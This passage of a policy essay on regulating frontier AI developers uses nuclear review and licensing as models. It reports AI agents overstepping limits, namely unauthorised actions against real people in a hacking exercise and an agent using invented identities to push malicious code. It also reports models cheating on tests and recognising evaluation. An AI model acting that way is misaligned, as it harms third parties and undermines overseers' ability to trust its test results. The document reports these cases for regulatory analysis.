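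More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones, and AISI infers that training methods have a substantial effect. If so, developers can lower the rate by changing how they train their models. This is encouraging for yardstick comparison, because a target is supposed to make developers do that.

A different test reversed the ranking within weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which seven models had open internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

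Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The number of actions therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models are several times more dangerous. Still, a regulator that had relied on the cheating results alone would have ranked Anthropic first and had no warning of this behaviour.

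The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's cyberattack tests. Officials can use this comparison of capability to judge how much damage the models could do if their safeguards failed, but not how well either company prevents that damage.

Regulators can also lose a developer to compare against without a merger. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. According to Politico, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic later that month to hold back their next models until American officials had tested them. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that most evaluations could resume.

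### What public scorecards measure

Scorecards cover more companies and look at their practices as well as their models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators cover topics such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

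| Developer | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute's index is good at showing which companies have published a framework, let outsiders test their models or protected staff who raise concerns. It is much weaker on anything a company keeps private, because the institute relies mainly on public documents and can't verify what companies report about themselves. For example, it doesn't assess spending on protecting model weights because developers rarely disclose it. A secretive company with good security could therefore score below an open one with poor security.

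Some indicators measure cooperation or policy views. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did, and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it would be safe. Endorsing the statement doesn't make a company's current models safer.

### Where comparison breaks down

The developers may all be unsafe. If a regulator used the index as a yardstick, Meta's target would be the average of the other eight scores, 1.27, so a D+ would be enough to pass. In the index's existential safety category, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, the best grade is a D+ and six companies get an F. A company could beat the average there with a plan that the reviewers consider inadequate.

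A ranking can also stay the same while the leading developers all lower their standards. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

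Yardstick comparison cancels out whatever the firms have in common. This is usually an advantage for water companies, because a drought raises everyone's costs and no single company is to blame. For AI developers, the common factor may be the danger. If all four developers in the example used a flawed training method that added 20 to every rate, A and B would still meet their targets.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of such shared flaws when they recreated the July incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. A regulator that only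 compared developers might single out Anthropic and miss a weakness across the industry.

Assessors also share methods. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of those frameworks. High ratings from both are therefore less reassuring than two independent judgements would be.

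Targets can also discourage effort if good results this year bring a stricter target next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic example is the Soviet factory manager who limited output so that planners wouldn't raise the next quota. Suppose developer C could cut its breach rate from 12 to 6 at once, but the regulator will make each year's result the next year's limit. If C instead improves by one point a year, it can show six years of steady progress and keep some slack throughout, while its agents commit breaches that it knew how to prevent.

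Shleifer's formula avoids this in principle, because C's own result isn't used to calculate C's target. The protection is weaker when there are few firms. C's improvement would lower each of the other three targets by 2 points, and if those developers responded by improving, C's target would fall too. C could ignore this effect if it were one of forty firms rather than one of four. If the regulator instead uses the best developer's result as the standard for everyone, the leader faces the full ratchet again. Fixing targets for several years reduces the problem, but the targets may go out of date because the industry changes so fast.

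### Ranking firms above a fixed floor

A regulator can set an absolute minimum safety standard for every developer, and use comparison only to rank those that meet it. English water companies already work under both kinds of rule, since legal limits on contaminants apply to each company regardless of how the others perform. If the standard allowed at most 10 breaches per 1,000 tasks, A and B would pass and C and D would fail, and these results wouldn't change if a developer left the market.

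A minimum standard answers the objection that all the firms may be unsafe, but only if it is set at the right level. Choosing that level takes judgement because catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data. The index shows that assessors can both rank companies and apply an absolute standard. Its reviewers grade against fixed criteria, which is why the top company gets only a C+.

Above the floor, comparison is most useful for deciding what to investigate. Anthropic's lower cheating rate is a reason to ask what it does differently in training and whether OpenAI could do the same. A poor ranking should lead to an inspection before a penalty, because with so few developers the gap may come from the test. Officials could make the results much more reliable by requiring every developer to have its current models tested on the same tasks, with the same access to their reasoning and the same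 network settings. AISI can't require any of this, because it depends on the companies' consent.

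## How often should safety performance be reviewed?

A developer that meets a minimum standard in January may fail it by June, because it will have trained new models and outsiders will have found new ways to attack the old ones. Regulators therefore have to repeat their checks. Nuclear regulators carry out a thorough review about every ten years and lighter checks every few months.

### What a periodic review examines

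Every British nuclear site operates under a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Condition 15 of the licence requires the operator to review its safety cases regularly and systematically. The condition doesn't set an interval, but the international norm is ten years, as in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a guide from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

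The operator checks whether its original safety argument still holds, since engineers will have modified the plant and parts will have aged. It also studies what has gone wrong since the last review. It compares the plant with the standards for a new one, so a reactor from the 1970s can't rely on having met the rules of its time. It then ranks the shortfalls by how much risk they add, and fixes each one or explains why a fix isn't reasonably practicable.

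ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors, describes three tiers of review. Shorter reviews take place every year or at each planned shutdown, the ten-yearly review is the middle tier, and an exceptional review follows an incident. ONR can also order a review, but rarely does.

The latest review of Sizewell B, Britain's only working pressurised water reactor, took about four years. EDF, which runs the plant, started in 2021 and submitted its results in January 2024. It listed 42 safety-significant improvements and 295 minor ones, and concluded that the plant was safe to run until 2035. ONR assessed the submission in 15 subjects and reported a year later. Its *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) found the review adequate in 12 of them. It found the review inadequate on faults, internal hazards and external hazards, because EDF had re-examined parts of the safety case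 too superficially and missed others altogether. ONR told EDF to redo that work, and said that until EDF had done so it couldn't judge whether the plant was fit to run for another ten years. It let the reactor keep running because no inspector had found an immediate danger.

EDF had also failed to finish some significant improvements from the previous review, in January 2015, although ONR's guidance normally allows two years to complete them. A review achieves little if the operator can leave its findings unresolved until the next one, so ONR planned a separate inspection of how quickly EDF was making these improvements.

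### Quarterly ratings in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates every reactor every three months under its Reactor Oversight Process, which it adopted in 2000. Plant owners report performance indicators each quarter, and NRC staff validate them. Inspectors add their own findings, which they grade green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high.

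The indicators and findings together place each reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), a compilation of ratings by an anti-nuclear group, explains the consequences. A reactor in column 1 gets only the baseline inspections. In columns 2 and 3 the NRC's regional office examines it more closely, and in columns 4 and 5 headquarters gets involved. Column 5 is for unacceptable performance. The matrix sets the expected response in advance, so officials don't have to negotiate one with a plant owner after a bad quarter, although the NRC manual allows deviations.

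The NRC designed the process to reassess a plant whenever new performance data arrives, not only at the end of the quarter. A serious inspection finding can therefore move a reactor to another column within weeks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's previous system rated reactors only about once every two years. The regulator could put poor performers on a watch list, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, this led to little more than observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list. The Union, an advocacy group, argues that quarterly ratings detect a decline earlier and let the owner correct it sooner. That is plausible if the indicators worsen before safety does. American nuclear engineers can learn which indicators do so from more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation, by Power Magazine's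 count, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

At Hunterston B, a Scottish power station that EDF also ran, ONR shortened the interval between reviews as the reactors aged. Each of the station's two reactors, numbered 3 and 4, had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, which formed vertical channels for the fuel and for the control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. Radiation slowly shrinks such bricks and makes them crack. If enough crack, the channels may bend and block the rods, and an earthquake would make this more likely.

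EDF's ten-yearly review used data from mid-2014 and predicted that this kind of cracking would start in 2019. The cracking appeared in 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy graphite review gets regulatory guidance*. The forecast had already proved wrong when ONR accepted the review in February 2017, on the understanding that EDF would keep inspecting the cores and that each inspection would determine how long a reactor could run.

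Under the safety case then in force, EDF intended to operate with no more than 350 cracked bricks per reactor, and it had analysis to show that a core could tolerate up to 700. Before inspecting a sample of Reactor 3's channels in March 2018, EDF told ONR what it expected to find and how it would respond to different results. If the results matched expectations, the reactor could run until September. Somewhat worse results might shorten that period. If it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks, EDF would need a new safety case before restarting.

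The inspection of Reactor 4's core found 25 cracked bricks. According to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), 11 of them had been damaged by a crack in another brick, an effect that EDF's forecasting model did not account for. A deliberately cautious estimate for the whole core was 505 cracked bricks. EDF kept the reactor shut while it wrote the new safety case, and ONR then allowed both reactors to run only for short periods.

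| ONR's decision | Reactor | Operation allowed | Limit on total energy produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | About 4 months | 16.025 terawatt-days |
| August 2020 | 3 | About 6 months | 16.425 terawatt-days |
| September 2020 | 4 | About 6 months | 16.25 terawatt-days |
| April 2021 | 3 and 4 | About 6 months each | 16.7 and 16.52 terawatt-days |

ONR set these limits in terawatt-days, which measure the energy a core has produced since it first started. Graphite ages with radiation rather than with time, so a reactor that stood idle for a month didn't use up any of its allowance.

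The new safety cases raised the number of cracked bricks that a core could supposedly tolerate from 700 to 1,331, or about 44 per cent of the bricks. EDF had exceeded its operating limit and then asked for a higher one, but ONR had first insisted on a better analysis of earthquakes, which uncovered problems as well as extra margin. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) records that some joints between bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than EDF had assumed, and that EDF's earlier model of the core had not properly represented the rocking of the building. EDF had to show that the control rods could still enter the core despite the weaker joints and the rocking.

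Nobody outside Britain runs reactors of this type, so ONR had almost no foreign standards to consult. It paid universities and a graphite committee for independent advice, and its advisers' own forecasts of the cracking roughly agreed with EDF's prediction of 781 cracked bricks in Reactor 3 after six more months. But ONR's inspector noted that EDF had not demonstrated any margin beyond 1,331 cracked bricks. Short permissions were a sensible response to this uncertainty, because a wrong forecast could do less damage if ONR relied on it for only six months.

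EDF announced on 27 August 2020, the date of ONR's report on Reactor 3, that it would close Hunterston B, which it had planned to run until March 2023. ONR didn't order the closure. Reactor 3 stopped in November 2021, and ONR's *Hunterston B moves into defuelling phase* (2022) reports that Reactor 4 followed on 7 January 2022. The duty to review safety continued after the reactors stopped, and ONR (2025) later assessed a new safety case for the defuelled station. A withdrawn AI model may need continued review too, since someone can still steal it while the developer keeps a copy.

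### How much a model can change between reviews

Sizewell B changed little between its second and third reviews, whereas a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in a year. One way to measure the change is by the length of task that a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. If that length doubles every D months, it grows between reviews T months apart by a factor of

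2^(T / D)

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles three times between yearly reviews. Models at each review could then complete tasks eight times as long as models could at the previous one. This figure depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate.

| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
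|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

The rate of progress can also change. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on another measure had become twice as fast. If progress on task length sped up by the same factor, the length would double every two months and grow 64-fold between yearly reviews. A law that sets a fixed review interval, as current laws do with their yearly framework reviews, can therefore become much weaker without anyone amending it.

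The time a review takes matters as much as the time between reviews. ONR took a year to assess EDF's submission on Sizewell B. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, an AI regulator that took as long would finish when the developer's newest models could handle tasks eight times as long as the assessed models could.

But a model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Many long tasks are harmless, such as tidying a company's accounts, while a short answer that supplies one missing step in making a weapon could be very dangerous. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what systems it can reach and how well its safeguards work. Giving an existing model control of the developer's live servers can increase the risk, and better monitoring can reduce it even as capability rises.

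The number of cracked bricks at Hunterston was also an imperfect measure of danger. Engineers treated a brick with one narrow crack as practically intact and worried more about bricks with wide cracks or several cracks. But EDF had a model that connected the pattern of cracks to whether the control rods would still go in. Nobody has a comparable model that converts task length into the probability of a catastrophe, so the growth factor is best used as a sign of how out of date the last review's evidence may be.

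### Dates, capability gains and incidents

A review on a fixed date is the hardest for a developer to avoid, because nobody has to prove that anything has happened to justify it. The regulator can also plan its staffing, with one full review a year for each of ten developers. But the developer knows the date too, so it could release its riskiest model the week after a review and have nearly a year before the next one. It could also tidy up its practices just for the review, as firms do for announced inspections.

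A review triggered by a capability gain comes when the old safety argument is most likely to have failed, but this approach takes more work. If each of ten developers had a full review whenever the length of tasks its models could complete doubled, and that happened every four months, the regulator would have to complete 30 reviews a year. Several might fall due at once, since developers tend to copy each other's advances.

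The easiest way for a developer to evade such a trigger is to improve its models in small steps. Suppose its last fully reviewed model could complete 10-hour tasks, and its next three can complete 13-, 17- and 22-hour tasks. Each increase is about 30 per cent, so a rule that compared each model only with the one before would never trigger a review. If the rule compares each model with the last fully reviewed one, the third new model triggers a review.

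A developer could also test its models half-heartedly, or leave out the supporting software that helps them perform best. Officials can limit this by running some of the tests themselves. Even when developers test honestly, the tests can't measure further gains once models can solve nearly every task in them.

Incident reviews take little work when there are few incidents, and they examine a real failure instead of a predicted one. But they happen only after something has gone wrong, and they depend on somebody recognising the incident and admitting to it. OpenAI's engineers were slow to recognise an incident in 2026. If every report leads to a burdensome review, staff will have a reason to classify an event as minor. The NRC's process is less exposed to this problem because its inspectors look for faults themselves, as well as reading what plant owners send.

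An incident at one firm can be evidence about the safety of other firms' systems. After an inspection of Reactor 3 showed that cracks could spread between bricks, EDF had to account for this in its forecasts for Reactor 4, which was about nine months younger. With AI, the affected systems may belong to competitors, so the regulator would need the power to examine the same issue across several firms, as bank supervisors do in horizontal examinations.

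### How the three triggers could work together

Each trigger covers some of the others' weaknesses, so a regulator could use all three and vary the depth of the review. The scheme below is an inference from nuclear practice and doesn't describe an existing regime.

| Trigger | What officials would examine | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Rates of unauthorised actions, capability scores and overdue repairs | A few days' work by the developer's standing team |
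| Task length doubles since the last full review, or six months pass | The safety argument for the most capable model, including internal use | Before the developer gives the model wider access |
| An incident or a serious inspection finding | The safeguard that failed, at every developer that relies on something similar | Within days |
| Every year | Security, staffing and the safety framework, judged against the best current practice | A fixed date |

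The six-month limit in the second row is a precaution against tests that are weak or have become too easy. The exact figures are judgements, and a regulator should expect to change them. Triggered reviews would not postpone the yearly one. ONR took the same approach at Sizewell B, where the next ten-yearly decision is still due in January 2035 however long EDF takes to redo its analysis.

To keep the workload manageable, officials would re-examine only the parts of a safety argument that a new model had weakened. If the model could complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, that might undermine the claim that it can't carry out a cyberattack alone, but not claims about the data centre's locks. Officials would use the yearly review to look for anything these narrower reviews had missed.

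The regulator and the developer should also agree before each test on what the possible results would mean, as EDF and ONR did before the inspection of March 2018. A developer close to a limit has an incentive to propose a higher one, and may also have good new evidence for it. The regulator can consider that evidence, but the old limit should apply until independent experts have checked the evidence.

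The consequences should depend on what the review finds. Sizewell B kept running because the fault lay in EDF's analysis and nobody had found an immediate danger. Hunterston's Reactor 3 stayed shut because EDF had exceeded an agreed limit. An AI developer with an incomplete review could get a short deadline to finish it, while one that exceeded a limit would have to stop the activity concerned, such as letting a new model work unsupervised inside the company. But AI regulators would have to decide much faster than ONR did. Reactor 3 was idle for 29 months before ONR let it restart. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled every four months, a model held back that long would return to compete with models that could complete tasks about 150 times as long.

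## What would licensing and re-licensing a developer involve?

A regulator that is unhappy with a review needs something it can withhold, such as a licence. No American law requires one for frontier AI. New York and Illinois will require large developers only to register. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as Tech Trenches' *Amodei and Altman Got the AI Gate They Wanted* points out. The signatories of the White House accord are still working on first steps, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

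### What a licence could permit

Officials could license a company, a training run, the internal use of a finished model, or its release.

| What needs permission | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developing frontier AI at all | Covers security, staffing and conduct across every model | Officials decide before anyone knows what the next model can do |
| A training run above some size | Comes before a dangerous model exists | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
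| Internal use of a trained model | Covers the months when a model may help build its successor | Officials must draw a line between testing a model and using it |
| Release to customers or the public | Officials have the most evidence | Too late to prevent theft or escape during development |

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how separate licences might fit together. Microsoft would need one for the data centres it rents to OpenAI. OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model there and a third to offer the model to customers. Smith argues against licensing only the release of models, because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly protected data centre during training.

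Smith's stages go straight from training to deployment, but the events of 2026 are a strong reason to treat internal use separately. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests, so a rule about releases would not have covered them.

Licensing every release could require a regulator to make about a hundred decisions a year, whereas ten two-year company licences would need only five renewals a year. A practical system would probably license the company, then require separate permission only for a model that crosses a capability threshold. Developers should have to make the strongest case for permission to publish a model's weights, because officials can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

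### From application to appeal

An application might contain the developer's safety framework, a safety case for its most capable model, its security plans and the names of the people with authority to stop a training run. Officials would compare these with published criteria, run their own tests and decide by a deadline. The law has to specify what happens if they miss the deadline. If applications are then approved automatically, an understaffed regulator will license developers it hasn't finished assessing, but if they are refused automatically, it can halt a company without giving a reason.

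The burden of proof matters more than anything else in the application. In simplified terms, officials should refuse a release if

p × H > B

where p is the probability that the release causes a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and B is the benefit the public would lose through refusal. Suppose H is $1 trillion and B is $1 billion. Refusal is then right whenever p is above 1 in 1,000. But nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000 for a frontier model. A developer that had to prove its risk was below 1 in 1,000 would fail, and so would officials who had to prove it was above. Whoever carries the burden loses.

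One compromise is to make the burden of proof depend on capability. The developer could go ahead below a threshold unless officials objected with reasons, but would have to persuade them before going ahead above it.

Licences usually come with conditions. Smith suggests secure facilities, protection against disloyal employees, regular tests during training, and monitoring of what people ask a released model and how it answers. If the conditions differ between developers, officials should publish them where security allows, so that competitors can see whether anyone has received easier terms.

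Frontier developers change their models every few months, so a licence also needs a quick procedure for changing its conditions during its term, known as variation. A developer could make small changes by notifying the regulator, but would need approval for larger ones, such as letting AI agents work unsupervised on the company's live systems.

Suspension stops a licensed activity temporarily, while revocation ends the licence. A suspension can be narrow. For example, officials might stop the developer from using a new model internally but let it keep running older models for customers, which would do much less damage than closing the company's services. They would also need to state what the developer must do to end the suspension.

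When a licence expires, the developer has to justify continuing, even if officials can't prove it has done anything wrong. Officials could renew the licence on the same terms, add conditions, grant a shorter term, or refuse. The US Federal Aviation Administration granted a shorter term when it renewed Boeing's authority to certify some of its own work for three years instead of five. A licence need not be exclusive, so officials can refuse one developer without choosing a successor, though some economists would have rivals compete for a licence when it expires.

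Appeals need their own deadlines, because during a long appeal a suspended developer could lose its market even if it eventually wins, and a developer allowed to continue could keep running a dangerous model. Emergency suspensions could stay in force during an appeal if a panel with technical expertise had to hear the case within weeks. The panel could check whether officials followed the criteria and gave adequate reasons, without redoing every test.

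### How the United States renews reactor licences

The NRC has made about a hundred decisions on whether to extend the licences of American reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 limits a licence to 40 years. Congress chose that term for financial and antitrust reasons, not because engineers expected reactors to wear out by then. The NRC can extend a licence by up to 20 years at a time, so a reactor with two extensions could run for 80 years. Calvert Cliffs in Maryland received the first extension in March 2000, and most of the country's reactors have since received one.

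The owner must show that it can manage the ageing of long-lived parts that don't move, such as the pressure vessel, the concrete containment building, pipes and cables. It must also revisit calculations that assumed a 40-year life, such as those predicting how brittle radiation will make the vessel. NRC staff also study the environmental effects.

Renewal reviews leave out security, emergency planning and most moving parts, such as motors, because inspectors already monitor these throughout the licence. Renewal also doesn't reopen the plant's basic safety requirements, whereas a British ten-yearly review would.

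By the end of 2025, the NRC had not refused any power reactor a license extension after a full review. Some owners gave up before that point, and a few cases developed unexpectedly.

| Reactor | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | Chosen as a test case for renewal, but closed in 1992 | Doubts about a brittle pressure vessel |
| Crystal River 3, Florida | Owner withdrew its application in 2013 | Damage to the containment building |
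| Indian Point 2, New York | Renewed in 2018, closed in 2020 | Settlement with the state, and low power prices |
| Turkey Point 3 and 4, Florida | Second extension granted in 2019, cut back in 2022, restored in 2024 | Incomplete environmental review |
| Diablo Canyon, California | Owner applied in 2009, withdrew in 2018 and applied again in 2023 | Changes in state energy policy |

A record without refusals doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality. Owners seldom pay for an application they expect to be refused, and preparing one makes them inspect parts they might otherwise neglect. But in 2007 the NRC's inspector general found that staff reports sometimes repeated the owner's application almost word for word, with little record of how the staff had checked it.

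A reactor can run past its licence's expiry date. If the owner applies for renewal at least five years before that date, the old licence normally stays valid until the NRC decides. Indian Point 2 passed its expiry date in September 2013 and ran for five more years before the NRC renewed its licence. The expiry date put less pressure on the owner than New York State did, because the state opposed the plant and the owner also needed a water-quality certificate from it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within a year on applications to keep existing reactors running.

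Renewal was most often in real doubt when the owner faced an expensive repair or when somebody outside the NRC could block the plant. Otherwise, renewal was close to a formality, although it still took the owner a lot of work.

The NRC's narrow review makes sense only if routine inspection covers everything else. An AI regulator without inspectors inside the companies would have to examine much more at renewal. If it had them, it could use renewal to look for problems that develop slowly, such as weak security, the loss of experienced safety staff or a framework that has fallen behind good practice. The regulator should apply the standards in force at renewal, because AI safety practice will change much more during a two-year licence than reactor design does in a decade.

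### What Amodei, Altman and ControlAI propose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved towards licensing in stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block the model's deployment.

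Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. It outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes his call for "mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". He would therefore license the testers rather than the developers. But his proposal would now let regulators block training and internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That amounts to a licence with the burden of proof reversed, since a developer may proceed unless officials stop it.

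For the most capable models, Amodei would shift some of the burden back to the developer. Officials would block a model that reached a set capability threshold unless its developer had improved safety and security to match. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. A qualified agency, perhaps the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would set the thresholds. Amodei doesn't suggest any values, so it is impossible to tell which current models the rule would affect.

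The speed limit would require a developer that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build successors, and the agency could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

How much the wait slows a developer depends on how often it trains a better model. If a new model arrives every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves the developer only 30 days to use each model to help build its successor, while a 14-day wait leaves 106 days. If a new model arrives every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep the developer's AI researchers a generation behind its best model.

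Whether the rule works will depend on two definitions. "Much more capable" has to mean much more capable than the last model that completed the wait, not just the previous model. "Safety research" is harder to define because some training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and better at research.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. The essay accepts that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. It proposes shared standards under which the limits would change over time and developers would demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold. That demonstration resembles the argument a licence applicant would have to make. But Altman and Brockman don't propose a licence or an official with power to reject the argument, so a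 developer that disagreed with the others about its own safeguards could continue.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is closest to a conventional licensing system. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants an independent federal commission with members from both parties, partly funded by fees from the companies it regulates. It would issue three kinds of licence:

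- A training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, which requires a plan for reducing risks and shutting down a dangerous system.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which requires them to track hardware and identify customers.
- An application licence for businesses that build products on a licensed model, with automatic approval for products very similar to existing ones.

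ControlAI's compute threshold of 10^17 operations per second looks far too low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip in 2023, can reach it, and they would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher. Together with the application licence, ControlAI's threshold could leave the regulator overseeing thousands of businesses instead of ten developers, and it would no longer be able to give each one the close attention that a small field allows.

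The commission would also enforce outright bans, including one on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so the ban, read strictly, would outlaw the company's current methods, whereas Amodei would only slow them down. ControlAI doesn't specify how long a licence would last, how a holder would renew it or how a company could appeal.

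Some members of Congress want a ban instead of licensing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

Licensing can protect established companies from competition, so the public has reason to be suspicious when one of them asks for it. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears that laboratories able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

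Amodei replies that his law would cover only frontier companies. This protects small start-ups but not a company trying to become the next frontier developer. Suppose a licence costs $50 million a year in staff, tests and fees. That is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual computing and infrastructure bill at its early 2026 rate, but 10 per cent of the budget of a challenger that spends $500 million a year. Delay could also hurt the challenger more, because an established company can keep selling its licensed models while it waits for a decision, whereas a newcomer may have nothing to sell.

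Entry already costs billions of dollars, so a well-designed licence would be a small extra barrier. Officials could reduce it by charging fees in proportion to spending, giving first applications the same deadlines as renewals, and granting provisional licences for limited trials. They should never cap the number of licences, ask whether the market needs another developer, or let existing companies keep easier terms just because they arrived first. It is harder to prevent those companies from writing the criteria, because they employ most of the experts. Smith warned that overly complex rules could entrench a few dominant companies, which is a good reason to keep the first set of conditions short.

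### Immature criteria and official discretion

In January 2024, Smith also called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy". Testers have learnt a lot since, but models have begun to recognise when they are being tested. An official who approves a model on weak evidence may make the public too confident in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that mandatory tests and audits would constrain developers much, since the major laboratories already test their models. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. A licence applicant could do the same.

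The first licences could require measures that don't depend on unsettled science, such as basic security. If those licences were short-term, the regulator could add better tests as researchers developed them. Leaving licence holders open to lawsuits would also give them a reason to guard against dangers that officials missed. Amodei takes this position, and would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

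Critics with very different politics worry about giving officials discretion. Le Pogam objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Secrecy makes discretion harder to check. For example, *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for the federal government's voluntary reviews of new models. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). Companies and voters who can't see the criteria can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a political favour.

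In June, Amodei wanted the power to block models limited to his four dangers, with safeguards against favouritism. His November plan keeps "a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), but adds "other national-security risks" to what models would be tested for. That category is much vaguer, and a hostile administration could use it against a company whose politics it disliked. Congress should therefore list the grounds for refusal and require officials to publish their reasons.

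### What American law allows

Congress can regulate frontier AI as interstate commerce, but an agency can't create a licensing system without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation for agency powers of great economic and political significance. A power to stop frontier training would very likely need it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress wants CAISSI to decide which risks are unacceptable, it should expressly delegate that decision and list the factors CAISSI must weigh.

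The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would supply many of the default rules. Before suspending or revoking a licence, an agency must normally give written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it. It can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the burden of proof in a formal hearing falls on whoever seeks the order, which would be the developer when it applies for a licence and the agency when it tries to revoke one.

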